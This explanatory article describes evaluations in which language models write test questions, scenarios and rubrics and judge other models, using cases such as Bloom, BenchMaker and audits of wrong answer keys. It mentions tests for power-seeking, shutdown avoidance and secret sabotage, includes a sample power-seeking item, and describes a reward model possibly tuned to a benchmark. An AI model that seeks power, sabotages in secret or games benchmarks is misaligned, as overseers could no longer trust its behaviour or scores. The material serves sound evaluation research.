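# Evaluations in which one language model writes the instructions or rubrics that another uses

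## What a chained evaluation is and who does what in it

An evaluation of a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) gives the model questions or situations and scores its responses. For a long time, people wrote most of the test material and scoring guidance. In a chained evaluation, language models write much of this, and the text from one run of a model becomes the instructions, test material or scoring guidance for a later run. Researchers use chained evaluations to measure knowledge and coding skill, as well as tendencies such as flattery, deception or resistance to shutdown.

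### One sentence passed down a chain

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model flatters its users, and describes the behaviour in one sentence: "The model praises a user's work more than the work deserves." This division of labour is common.

A *scenario writer* reads the sentence and describes a situation, a user and a setting for testing the behavior. It writes that a first-time novelist shares an opening chapter full of clichés and wants feedback before sending it to literary agents. This scenario narrows the researcher's sentence from any work by any user to fiction by a nervous beginner. If most of the other scenarios also feature nervous beginners, the test will miss a model that flatters executives about their business plans.

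A *rollout agent* carries out the scenario by playing the user. It has to write the chapter, which may turn out better than the scenario's description, "full of clichés". It also writes the user's message, and adds that the novelist spent three years on the book and has just lost a parent. The scenario didn't call for the bereavement. That detail is *framing*, meaning wording, emphasis or assumptions that shift later behaviour or scores without being part of what the researcher wants to measure. If the *target*, the model under test, answers warmly, that may be tact. Suppose it replies that the imagery is vivid and the voice strong, but that the first page relies on stock phrases.

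A *rubric writer* turns the researcher's sentence into a *rubric*, an explicit list of criteria for scoring the reply. Here the criteria are that the reply must name a specific weakness, must not open with praise and must avoid superlatives. The rubric omits the researcher's phrase "more than the work deserves". To judge that, a scorer would have to compare the praise with the chapter, but a scorer could apply all three criteria without looking at the chapter.

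The *judge* scores the reply against the rubric, passing it on the first and third criteria and failing it on the second because it opens with a compliment. A different judge might also fail it on the first, reasoning that "stock phrases" is not specific. Although no single step was absurd, after a few hundred scenarios the researcher has a percentage labelled "flattery" that partly measures how often the target begins its feedback to anxious novelists with a compliment.

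Not every chain has all these parts. In tests of knowledge, an *item writer* replaces the scenario writer and rollout agent. It writes *items*, which are single questions or tasks, each with an answer key if there is a right answer.

### Instances and models

An *instance* is one run of a language model with its own context, the text available to that run. The model itself is the set of trained numbers, or weights, that every run uses. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), a study of what a model's "I" can refer to, makes the same distinction. Under the "weights" reading, anything that runs the same weights is the same individual, while under the "instance" reading, the individual is only this process with this context.

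In a chain, a judge may run on the same weights as the rubric writer and still have no access to the rubric writer's reason for ruling out opening praise, because that reasoning stayed in another context. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for software developers, compares the loss of information at such handoffs to a game of telephone.

Two instances of the same model are not independent even in separate contexts, because they share weights and so have the same habits. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and reported that single models repeat themselves from run to run and that different models give similar answers. The strength of this effect is disputed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the original study used answers to unrelated requests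 as its baseline, and any two answers to the same request will look alike by that standard. They still found some similarity with a stricter comparison, and they found that prompting alone reliably makes answers more varied. These results suggest that a hundred scenarios from one writer model may contain far fewer than a hundred different situations, and that better instructions can increase the variety.

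Instances also share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, and more so when they share a developer or base architecture or are individually accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how this affects a panel of judges. Its main panel had ten judges, made from five openly available models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means that one judge's errors are no guide to another's and 1 means that they always err together. With n judges and average correlation ρ, a panel carries about as much independent evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) judges, which here comes to 3.5. The errors of judges trained identically except for the random seed correlated at 0.36 to 0.39. Even three leading models from different providers,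 each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, had errors that correlated at 0.56, so together they counted for about 1.4 independent judges.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs and had models look for them. With the same model, reviewers in a new session did slightly better than reviewers in the session that had produced the work, but the difference was well within chance (28.6 against 27.1 percent on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real). One fresh review by the same model plus one by a different model found 56.7 percent of the errors, against 42.7 percent for two fresh reviews by the same model. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. This small, single-author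 study, which excluded one baseline run because its origin was doubtful, gives little support to the idea that a clean context by itself makes a checker independent.

### Notation and kinds of rubric

Let x be the task, meaning everything the target receives, and y the target's response, which in a conversation is the whole transcript. A rubric writer G produces a rubric from the task, R = G(x), and a judge J produces a score, s = J(x, y, R). In this basic form G never reads y, so it cannot tailor the criteria to a particular response. G and J may be two instances of one model, as in the baseline in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), where a model reads only the user's prompt, writes four to seven criteria, and then uses them to choose between two responses.

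Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, provide a full working case. Their x is a reported software problem together with the code as it stood before anyone fixed it, and y is a patch, a proposed change to that code. One agent explores the code and writes yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). A separate judge, with no access to the code beyond the patch, marks each criterion as met (v = 1) or unmet (v = 0). The score is the weighted share of criteria met:

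s = (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

If the flattery rubric gives a weight of 3 to naming a weakness and 1 to each of the other two criteria, the novelist's reply scores (3 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 0.8. If the rubric writer had instead given the 3 to the ban on opening praise, the same reply would score (1 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 0.4, even though the judge's verdicts were the same. Gerek and colleagues withhold the weights from their judge so that knowing which criteria matter most cannot sway its verdicts.

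Rubrics differ in how finely they divide quality. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, take three levels from educational testing:

| Type | What the judge returns | In the flattery example |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | One overall score | "Rate the flattery from 1 to 10" |
| Analytic | A score for each dimension | Separate scores for accuracy of praise, candour about faults and tone |
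| Atomic | Yes or no for each small statement | "The reply names a specific weakness" |

Chen and colleagues treat the holistic kind more as a forerunner of the rubric than as a true rubric, because its criteria are unstated. Atomic criteria are the easiest to check one at a time, but using them makes it easy to lose a quality that depends on comparison, as happened with "deserves".

### Specification errors and execution errors

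When a chain gives a wrong score, the fault may lie in the instructions or rubric (a *specification error*) or in how a later instance carried out sound instructions (an *execution error*). Gerek and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction within their score. They use "item-sampling error" for cases where the generated criteria differ from the task's real requirements, and "rating error" for cases where the judge's verdicts on the criteria are wrong.

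Telling a specification error from an execution error requires changing one part of the chain and keeping the rest fixed. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had judges compare pairs of responses with a rubric the judges had generated, and again with a *reference rubric*, written by people as the standard. The judge model and its settings stayed the same, so a change in accuracy reflects the rubric. One of their cases shows a specification error. A user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The generated rubric scored the arithmetic, which favoured a response that made up a rate of 3 percent over one that asked for the rate. In another case, the rubric was sound but the judge did not follow it. The judge noted that a response failed the requirement for a complete replacement piece of code, then preferred that response anyway for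 its better explanation. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) lists other execution errors, in which judges overlooked stated requirements or imposed ones that the rubric did not contain.

The roles of rubric writer and judge are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, because flaws in the rubric affect the judge's scores. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical request to add a column of totals to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets alone. One attempt gets the totals right but restyles a header on another sheet. Under the criterion "no other sheet is modified", some judges will fail it and some will not. They disagree because the criterion doesn't say whether styling counts, though the disagreement looks like careless judging. In the same example, one attempt enters live formulas and another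 pastes in fixed numbers. No criterion covers the difference, so even the most careful judge gives both the same score.

### What the numbers measure

*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement comes out the same when someone repeats it. In a chained evaluation, repeating different steps tests different parts of the chain. Scoring one transcript five times tests only the judge. Writing the rubric or the scenarios again from scratch tests more of the chain and will usually reveal more variation.

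*Validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. It is called construct validity when the thing measured is an abstract quality. A test can be reliable without being valid. In *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), Anthropic staff describe running a test of social bias on which some of their models scored zero, the ideal result. A colleague who had helped develop the test suggested checking whether the models were answering the questions, and they were not. Repeating the run would presumably have produced the same score. Weak validity is not limited to chained evaluations. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, found that their key concepts often lacked a proper definition.

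To check a chain, researchers usually compare its scores with those of people or with some other trusted result. *Rank correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores agree on order. Suppose people rank four models A, B, C, D, and a judge ranks them B, A, C, D. Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Here it is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs. Here five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Both coefficients run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Kendall's W measures agreement among three or more rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. All three measures depend only on the order of the scores, so a judge that rates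 every reply three points too high can still have a perfect rank correlation.

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of response pairs in which the judge prefers the response that people preferred. Picking between the two at random gives 50 percent on average.

These measures can give quite different impressions of the same chain. Gerek and colleagues ranked fifteen coding systems by the rubric scores of their failed patches, and the order almost exactly matched the ranking by share of problems solved (Spearman coefficient 0.968). When a working patch and a failing patch for the same problem were compared, the working one scored higher about 83 percent of the time. Averaging over hundreds of problems cancels many individual mistakes, which helps when comparing systems but not when deciding whether to accept a single patch.

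### Why researchers build chains

Expert labour is expensive. According to Chen and colleagues, the medical benchmark HealthBench needed 262 physicians to write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Gerek and colleagues paid a median of 25 cents to have a model write a rubric and half a cent for each judgment. Their rubrics were for code rather than medicine, but at that price 5,000 would cost $1,250. Models are also faster. The social-bias test that Anthropic ran had taken eight people about six months to build, whereas the company's models could write multiple-choice tests in minutes. Models can also write tests that cover many situations around one behaviour instead of a handful. New tests are useful because, as Anthropic points out, published ones can end up in the training data of new models, which may then do well because they were trained on the questions.

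In 2022 Perez and colleagues had language models write multiple-choice questions about model behaviour. According to Chen and colleagues, evaluators began around 2023 to replace overall impressions with explicit criteria that a model could apply, and by 2024 there were methods for having a model extract a checklist from a user's instruction. In December 2025 Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues released *Bloom*, a pipeline that turns a description of a behaviour into scored transcripts. In January 2026 Anthropic released 70 new scenarios for Petri, a tool in which one model probes another through simulated conversations. Gerek and colleagues' system for code dates from November 2026.

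Researchers give up having a person read every item and criterion. In 2023 Anthropic still relied on people to verify the accuracy of model-written tests, and warned that such tests could inherit the models' social biases and fabrications in ways that are hard to separate from the results. Gerek and colleagues define the right requirements for a patch as those a maintainer familiar with the code would set, but in their study the rubric-writing agent estimated these requirements and no maintainer set them.

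## Writing test questions with a model, and checking them

A model that writes test questions receives a description, such as "high-school algebra" or "wants more power than its task requires", and returns questions with answer keys. In a test of knowledge, the key is the right answer. The model has to solve an algebra problem to write its key, and it may solve it wrongly. A test of behaviour has no right answer, so the key records which response counts as showing the behaviour. The model usually starts from that key ("write something a power-seeking system would agree with") and may produce a question that doesn't fit it.

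### An early example with 154 behaviours

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) used Anthropic's models to write tests for 154 behaviours, including agreeableness, religious belief and a stated wish to avoid shutdown. They first released the work in 2022, when models were far weaker than they are now.

For 133 of the tests, the researchers gave the writer a description of a person, such as someone who "is agreeable", and asked it for first-person statements that this person would agree with and others would not. It produced 5,000 statements, then another 5,000 from the same prompt with "agree" and "disagree" swapped. A second model estimated how likely the person was to agree with each statement. For each label (agree or disagree), the researchers kept up to 500 statements, choosing those where the second model was most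 confident of the intended label. In symbols, the writer samples a statement x for a given label y from p(x | y), and the second model estimates p(y | x). A fixed template then turned each remaining statement into a yes-or-no question about whether the target would say it.

Tests of risks from advanced AI used two-choice questions in 16 categories. For each category, the researchers wrote ten examples by hand and showed the writer a random five each time. They had the second model score tens of thousands of candidates for relevance and label, then kept 500 questions with (A) as the keyed answer and 500 with (B), so a target that always answers "A" scores 50 percent. A test of gender bias, whose 3,000 sentences each had to meet several grammatical conditions, took the most work. The researchers spent 40 hours developing its sequence of writing and filtering steps.

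Crowdworkers then checked at least 100 examples from each of the 133 tests, with three people reading each example. The majority agreed with the label 95.7 percent of the time (a more detailed passage in the paper gives 95.5), and the average relevance rating was 4.4 out of 5. Crowdworkers had also written questions for the AI-risk categories. In these categories, checkers agreed with 93 percent of the labels on model-written questions and 97 percent on human-written ones, and rated their relevance at 4.13 and 4.39 respectively.

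A test question can have the correct label and still be a poor question. Perez and colleagues asked a model for statements that would separate people who share the philosopher Derek Parfit's beliefs from people who don't. For the "disagree" side, the model produced statements such as "I support slavery". Parfit would disagree with that, but so would almost everyone else, so the question can't pick out his followers. Crowdworkers also noticed that many questions were near-copies of one another and that most tested extreme versions of a trait. The filter that raised the share of correct labels was partly responsible, because the statements that a model labels most confidently tend to be the most stereotypical.

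The filter was not independent of the writer either, because it was the preference model that had supplied the reward during the writer's training. The writer had therefore learned to produce text that this model rated highly. The filter's confidence tracked the crowdworkers' judgments across ten tests, which suggests that it caught many bad items. But it would have missed items that were bad because of a misunderstanding both models shared.

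### The AI-risk questions two years later

In 2024 researchers re-examined the AI-risk questions, a set of 24,500 in 16 categories, about a third of them written by humans. If the human-written and model-written questions in a category measure the same thing, a target should give the keyed answer about equally often on both. The researchers found average gaps of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the worst case, Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25 percent of the human-written questions and 88 percent of the model-written ones, so two researchers who each used only one of the sets would have reached opposite conclusions.

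Some faults were visible from reading the questions. Answer choices contained hints, such as "(CORRECT)" after one option or "(DON'T PICK THIS)" after another, which the team attributed to imitation of training text rather than collusion between models. Some items had no question, and some appeared more than ten times. Human-written questions followed one layout and always ended with "Answer:", while model-written ones used various headings and never ended that way.

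The team also reported that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were entirely inverted. Under an inverted key, a model that chooses the power-seeking option 12 percent of the time scores 88 percent, so the most striking result, the gap between 25 and 88, may be due more to the key than to the questions. The crowdworkers' agreement in 2022 was 93 percent. With two of the sixteen categories inverted, average agreement could not have exceeded 87.5 percent, so the keys were presumably inverted after that check and before other researchers downloaded the files.

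The team converted each power-seeking question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A simple linear classifier used these to distinguish human-written from model-written questions with 99 percent accuracy, although the researchers had trouble doing so by eye. This shows that the two sets differ but not which is worse, and the difference in layout could account for part of the result. When the team had a newer model rewrite the questions and steered it towards topics from the human-written set, the classifier's accuracy fell to 70 percent and the gap in answers fell to 2 or 3 points. This suggests that much of the original gap came from using an older model to write the questions and from a different choice of topics.

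The team decided not to treat the human-written questions as the standard and the model-written ones as the deviation after a language model, GPT-4o mini, graded all the questions from 1 to 10. Model-written questions averaged 8.1, the examples that Anthropic's researchers had written by hand 7.5, and the crowdworkers' questions 7.2. The grading instructions explain some of the gap, since they capped any question that simply asks for a preference at 7 and reserved higher scores for realistic situations. But the people who checked labels and relevance in 2022 had rated the human-written questions slightly higher on the same categories.

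Newer models show the same pattern. In *CHIMERA* (2026), two models ranked mathematics and physics problems without knowing who wrote them, and both placed model-written problems above human-curated ones from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test. The model-written problems may be clearer, or the two models may favor the way models write. A ranking by models alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

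### Checking a test without reading every question

The 2024 team built a new set of questions and ran three kinds of automatic check on it. Each check can be useful but misses a kind of problem because of how it works.

For the first check, GPT-4o mini graded each question's quality using a ten-level rubric and twelve graded examples, and the team discarded any question that scored below 7. Under the rubric, a question with a wrong answer key should score no more than 3. Discarding the low scorers raised the average grade from 8.1 to 8.5, but a cut-off raises the average of any set, so the increase is little evidence of quality. To reduce favouritism, the team used a writer (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a grader from different developers. The research on correlated errors suggests that this gives only partial protection. If both models treat accepting any promotion as power-seeking, a question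 built on that idea will get a high grade.

*Limit testing* checks whether a question can draw out both answers. Take this invented item, keyed (A) for power-seeking:

> A hospital offers you, its scheduling assistant, control of the drug budget as well. Do you accept? (A) Yes, I could coordinate care better. (B) No, the pharmacy staff should keep it.

The tester first asks a model the question alone, and it answers (B). When the tester adds a definition of power-seeking and asks for the most power-seeking answer, the model switches to (A). It returns to (B) when asked for the least power-seeking answer. The item passes because the answer changes in line with the key. If the key were inverted, the "most" run would score 0 and the "least" run 1, revealing the error. If option (B) instead read "No, I would rather run the whole hospital", both options would involve seeking power, and the model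 might well give the same answer in all three runs. The team called such items brittle and revised or discarded them.

Across a whole set, the three runs might give 30 percent keyed answers by default, 95 at the maximum and 4 at the minimum. That is a wide range, and the few items whose answers don't change are worth rereading. But a narrow range can also come from a weak instruction. Automatically tuning the prompt raised the reachable maximum by up to 35 points on some sets without changing the questions. Some models refuse to act out the bad behavior. The method also makes little sense for knowledge, since telling a model to be maximally knowledgeable doesn't teach it the answer.

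The more serious weakness is that limit testing favors obvious questions. A question would pass easily if one of its options ended with "(Hint: the system is seeking power)". A pass shows that a model can tell which option the tester regards as power-seeking, but it does not show whether choosing that option is related to how the model behaves when it has real control over something.

Finally, the team measured diversity with two statistics on the embeddings. The *normalized volume ratio* takes the distance between the lowest and highest value in each dimension, multiplies these distances into a volume and compares it, on a logarithmic scale, with the volume of the whole space. *Embedding diversity entropy* measures how evenly the questions vary in different directions. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance that lies along direction i, and there are d directions, then

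EDE = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_d log p_d) / log d

With two directions and variance split evenly, this is 1. With a 90–10 split it is about 0.47.

Both measures can mislead. The volume ratio depends only on extremes, so a single garbled question far from the rest makes a set look more diverse. The entropy ignores scale, so a hundred questions that barely differ can score near 1 if their differences point in many directions. On the new questions, the volume ratio was on average 2.9 percent higher than on Anthropic's model-written set, and the entropy was about 1 percent lower. The researchers advised caution with both numbers. Neither measure depends on how targets answer the questions.

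### Questions with a right answer

Perez and colleagues expected their approach to work less well for testing knowledge, because a model can't write a reliable answer key for a question it can't solve. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, measured this problem and tried to fix it. Their system, BenchMaker, takes a short description of what to test and has a model write the questions, reasoning and answers. The default model is GPT-4o mini, a small one.

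They began with a plain request for questions and compared the results with MATH, a widely used set of competition problems. The answer keys scored 0.692 for correctness, on a scale where MATH scores 1. The questions stayed on topic, but they were less varied than MATH's, and the difficulty levels the writing model assigned had little to do with how often models failed the questions.

BenchMaker tries to catch wrong answer keys in two ways. In stepwise self-correction, the model writing the item checks its work after each part and starts again if it finds an error. Checking only the finished item had given small gains in mathematics and almost none elsewhere. In the contrastive step, the model answers its own question several times from scratch. If the key is 12 but the model gets 15 in seven of ten attempts and 12 in the other three, it compares the reasoning for the two answers and decides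 which to keep. Comparing two solutions is easier than judging one in isolation. However, the model doesn't make this comparison if most of its attempts repeat the mistake in the key.

Yuan and colleagues added their techniques one after another, which shows what each contributed in mathematics:

| Version | Correct keys (MATH = 1) | Error rate of 21 models on the hardest questions | Correlation with scores on MATH |
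|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.692 | 0.570 | 0.654 |
| + measures to increase variety | 0.660 | 0.548 | 0.780 |
| + stepwise self-correction | 0.928 | 0.481 | 0.792 |
| + contrastive step | 0.987 | 0.434 | 0.851 |
| + hard questions as models for new ones | 0.971 | 0.601 | 0.895 |
| + strategies for raising difficulty (full system) | 0.922 | 0.650 | 0.931 |

Self-correction produced most of the improvement in the answer keys. As the keys improved, the hardest questions appeared to get easier, probably because models had been losing marks for right answers, as Yuan and colleagues suggest. In the last two rows, correctness fell while the correlation with MATH kept rising, so a close match with an established test is no evidence that the keys are right. The full system reached a correlation of 0.969 with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, at half a cent per question. But the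 21 models ranged from small ones released in 2023 to DeepSeek-V3, and almost any reasonable test would rank many of them correctly.

The correctness scores also need care because they come from another model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Yuan and colleagues noticed that it gave lower marks when it wrote longer judgments, even on MATH, where they assumed every answer key was right, and they corrected for this statistically. They also read 80 generated items themselves and found three wrong keys and three confusing questions, an error rate of 7.5 percent. With a sample that small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent. The judge model flagged five items, only three of which were among those six.

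To make its questions more varied, BenchMaker gives the writing model random attributes to include, has it write five candidates and keeps the one whose vocabulary differs most from the examples the model was shown. The questions became more varied in vocabulary and meaning, but not in what Yuan and colleagues call behaviour diversity, which compares questions by which of the 21 models answer them correctly. If two questions have different stories and numbers but the same models pass both, the second adds little to the first. The average difference between questions on this measure stayed at about 0.365, so the added variety was largely superficial.

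### Writing hard questions on purpose

A model that can write questions of a chosen difficulty could keep a test useful as the models being tested improve. Asking a model for hard questions doesn't work well, and neither does asking it how hard a question is. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o wrote 385 programming problems after being told to make them "Hard", then labelled 384 of them "Medium". It also labelled most real "Hard" problems "Easy", so its labels are too erratic to show whether the new problems were hard.

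BenchMaker instead has the writer model answer its own question T times, and uses the share of attempts that disagree with the answer key as the difficulty label, γ. For general knowledge questions, the model's own difficulty ratings had a correlation of 0.089 with the actual error rates of the 21 models, while γ had a correlation of 0.415.

A wrong key also produces a high γ, because a model that solves the problem correctly will never match the key. BenchMaker uses the items with the highest γ as examples for writing harder ones, so it may be selecting for wrong keys as well as difficulty. This could explain the drop in correctness in the last two rows of the table, but it is also harder to write a correct key for a hard question.

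*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared six models as writers of test questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. The models wrote 16,669 questions, of which 14,893 passed automatic checks. The share removed ranged from 3.5 percent for GPT-5 mini to 14.1 percent for a Qwen3 model. The checks removed questions with errors in the answer key, as well as questions that were ambiguous or broke the format.

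They also measured *discrimination*, the correlation between getting a question right and doing well on the rest of the test. Questions with high discrimination separate strong models from weak ones, while those near zero add noise. Models that had more of their questions rejected tended to have lower discrimination on the remaining ones (correlation −0.62), and Zheng and colleagues conclude that many questions look hard because something is wrong with them. This is plausible, but the correlation rests on six question-writing models. It is only about −0.15 in their figures without GPT-5 mini, which had the fewest rejected questions and the highest discrimination. They also found that skill at answering questions was only weakly correlated with skill at writing them (0.37), so the top model on a leaderboard may not write good questions.

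### Finding wrong keys from the answers

Once many models have taken a test, a simple way to find faulty questions is to recheck those that almost every model got wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of models on statistics exams, flagged multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly. This check found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam and none in two other exams. People had written all three exams, which is another reason not to assume that human-written keys are correct.

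Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, developed a more sensitive version with 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven existing benchmarks. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes the chance that model m matches the key on item i as

P = cᵢ + (dᵢ − cᵢ) · σ(aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The floor c is roughly the chance of a lucky guess, and the ceiling d is the chance that an extremely able model matches the answer key.

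On a hard item with a correct key, weak models fail and strong models succeed, so the ceiling, meaning the success rate that the strongest models approach, is near 1. If the key is wrong, weak models sometimes match it by accident, while strong models find the true answer and are marked wrong. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flag it if 0 fits better. Of the 874 flagged items, 81 percent had a wrong key or no single defensible answer, compared with 3 percent of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95 percent had a wrong key. A simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagree with the key, was right for 91.5 percent of its top 200.

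These percentages are partly circular. For most items, GPT-5.4 decided whether a key was wrong by weighing the judgments of several strong models, so strong models both flagged the suspect keys and confirmed that they were wrong. But Land and Bikel also read flagged items by hand to see what had gone wrong, and some of the errors can be recognized without expertise. For example, the keyed response to a question about business etiquette in Japan claimed that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Many bad keys came from mechanical rules for building the test, such as inserting a flaw into one response and marking the other as better regardless of its own faults. Others came unchanged from older datasets.

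This kind of audit can't detect an error that all the models share. If the model that writes an item puts a wrong answer in the key and the models being tested give the same wrong answer, they are marked correct and the item looks easy. This is a real possibility for model-written tests because the errors of leading models are strongly correlated. Only an outside source, such as an expert, a calculation or a document, can reveal the error.

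*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) shows why outside expertise matters. It re-examined a test in which models calculate medical scores from patient records. Some answer keys were based on misread facts, and others combined the right facts incorrectly. Some questions could not be answered because the record lacked information the calculation needed. Models lost marks for declining to answer these, although a careful clinician would want them to decline. The paper proposes keeping such questions and changing the key to "not available". Physicians reviewed seven flagged cases and agreed that each contained an error, which is encouraging, though the sample is small.

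### Wrong options and failed repairs

In a multiple-choice item, the wrong options, called distractors, need checking too. The makers of MMLU-Pro had a model add distractors to an older test to make it harder. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), which presents a checking tool unrelated to BenchMaker, found that the share of items with a distractor that was in fact correct then rose from 10 to 22 percent, and the share with implausible distractors from 7 to 17 percent. For example, one question asks how much an element's atomic number changes. The marked answer is "zero", but the model had added the option "does not change". The models being tested split between the two right answers, so accuracy fell and the question seemed harder. These rates are estimates by language-model judges whose agreement with people was only moderate. Even so, they cast doubt on Yuan and colleagues'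 use of MMLU-Pro as the human standard for measuring BenchMaker, since models wrote part of it.

A model asked to repair test questions can leave many faults in place and add new ones. Balepur and colleagues gave three recent models items from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with a list of each item's writing faults. The share of items with at least two faults fell from 97 percent to between 64 and 68 percent, but more than half of the rewritten items had a fault that the original did not. A rewritten item therefore needs the same checks as a new one.

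### When wrong keys change a ranking

A researcher who only wants to know which of two models is better might tolerate some wrong keys, and Yuan and colleagues offer a proof that this is safe. Let K be the share of items with bad keys, θ a model's accuracy on the good items, and p the chance that it matches a bad key. Its observed accuracy is

π = (1 − K)θ + Kp

If models A and B have the same p, then π_A − π_B = (1 − K)(θ_A − θ_B). The bad keys shrink the difference but can't reverse it, and a smaller difference takes more questions to detect.

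The proof depends on p being the same for both models, and Land and Bikel found a case where it was not. One leading reward model, a model trained to score responses, agreed with the wrong keys 78 percent of the time, against 38 percent for similar models. They suspect that it had trained on overlapping data or had been tuned too closely to the benchmark. The formula shows the effect of such a gap when 10 percent of the keys are bad and A is right on 80 percent of the good items and B on 78 percent. If both models match bad keys 38 percent of the time, A scores 75.8 percent and B scores 74.0. If B instead matches them 78 percent of the time and A stays at 38, B scores 78.0 percent and beats A, although B is the weaker model. A target that also wrote the test could gain in the same way, by repeating the mistakes in its own keys.

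## Writing scenarios and instructions for the models that run the test

Unlike a multiple-choice question, a scenario needs another model, the rollout agent, to act it out. The scenario specifies who the user is, what the user wants and what the target can do, but it usually leaves the wording of the conversation open. Two runs of the same scenario can therefore test the target in different ways. Bloom, a pipeline that Gupta and colleagues released in December 2025, is a useful case because they changed its stages separately and reported how the scores changed.

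### How Bloom turns a description into scores

The researcher gives Bloom a *seed*, a configuration file with a description of the behaviour, any example transcripts, and settings such as which model fills each role. Bloom then works in four stages, and a further model summarises the results. The system prompt in the table is the set of standing instructions the target reads before the conversation begins.

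| Stage | What the model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The description and any example transcripts | An account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters, with summaries of the examples |
| Ideation | The description and that account | Scenarios, each with a situation, a user, a system prompt for the target, a setting and an example of how the behaviour might appear |
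| Rollout | One scenario | The final system prompt, the user's messages and the results of any tools the target uses |
| Judgment | The finished transcript | A score from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present, scores for other qualities such as realism, and a summary |
| Meta-judgment | All the scores and summaries | A report on the whole set |

In the flattery example, the model in the understanding stage might write that models flatter people who are emotionally invested in their work. This could lead the ideation stage to produce scenarios with nervous novelists and leave out confident executives. Bloom also reuses this description in later stages, partly to keep each model on topic and partly to stop models from refusing to write about harmful behaviour. A narrow idea of flattery in the first stage can therefore also reach the judge.

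The rollout agent also ends the conversation, either at the maximum number of turns or earlier if it judges that the target has shown the behaviour. When Gupta and colleagues allowed 25 turns in a test of *self-preferential bias* (a model favouring its own work when it should be neutral), the agent stopped 45 percent of the conversations early for this reason. They also found that targets sometimes took back a biased first answer when the conversation continued, so stopping early can prevent that correction and raise the score.

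The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of rollouts that score 7 or more out of 10. Suppose ten rollouts score 2, 3, 8, 1, 7, 6, 9, 4, 6 and 2. Three of them score 7 or higher, so the elicitation rate is 30 percent. A judge that gave every transcript one more point would turn the two 6s into 7s and raise the rate to 50 percent without changing the transcripts' ranking.

A rate of 30 percent means that the target misbehaved in 30 percent of the conversations that Bloom designed to bring the behaviour out, not in 30 percent of its conversations with real users. The rate could be quite different with another seed, and Gupta and colleagues advise researchers always to report the seed with the rate. Their own results cover 16 models and four behaviours, with three sets of 100 rollouts for each combination. In the sabotage test, the system prompt instructs the target to carry out a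 harmful side task in secret, so the rate reflects the target's ability and willingness to follow that instruction and does not show whether it would sabotage anything unprompted.

### Checking Bloom on models with known behaviour

Nobody knows how often a model really flatters or deceives, so Bloom's estimates can't be checked against a true rate. Gupta and colleagues therefore altered models on purpose, writing ten system prompts that each gave Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 an odd trait, such as growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on or defending the interests of inanimate objects. They ran 50 rollouts on each altered model and 50 on the same model without the prompt, and repeated this three times. Neither the rollout agent nor the judge could see the prompt that created the trait.

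Bloom gave clearly higher scores to the altered model for nine of the ten traits, with or without example transcripts. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one, so there was no difference to detect. The meta-judge's reports fit this explanation, describing the ordinary model's self-promotion as "significant" and the altered model's as "moderate".

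This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong trait, but the test was easy. The prompt that created each trait used exactly the same description as Bloom's seed, so a model that follows the prompt will show the trait in the form Bloom tests for. A weak tendency learned in training may look different, and the researcher may describe it badly.

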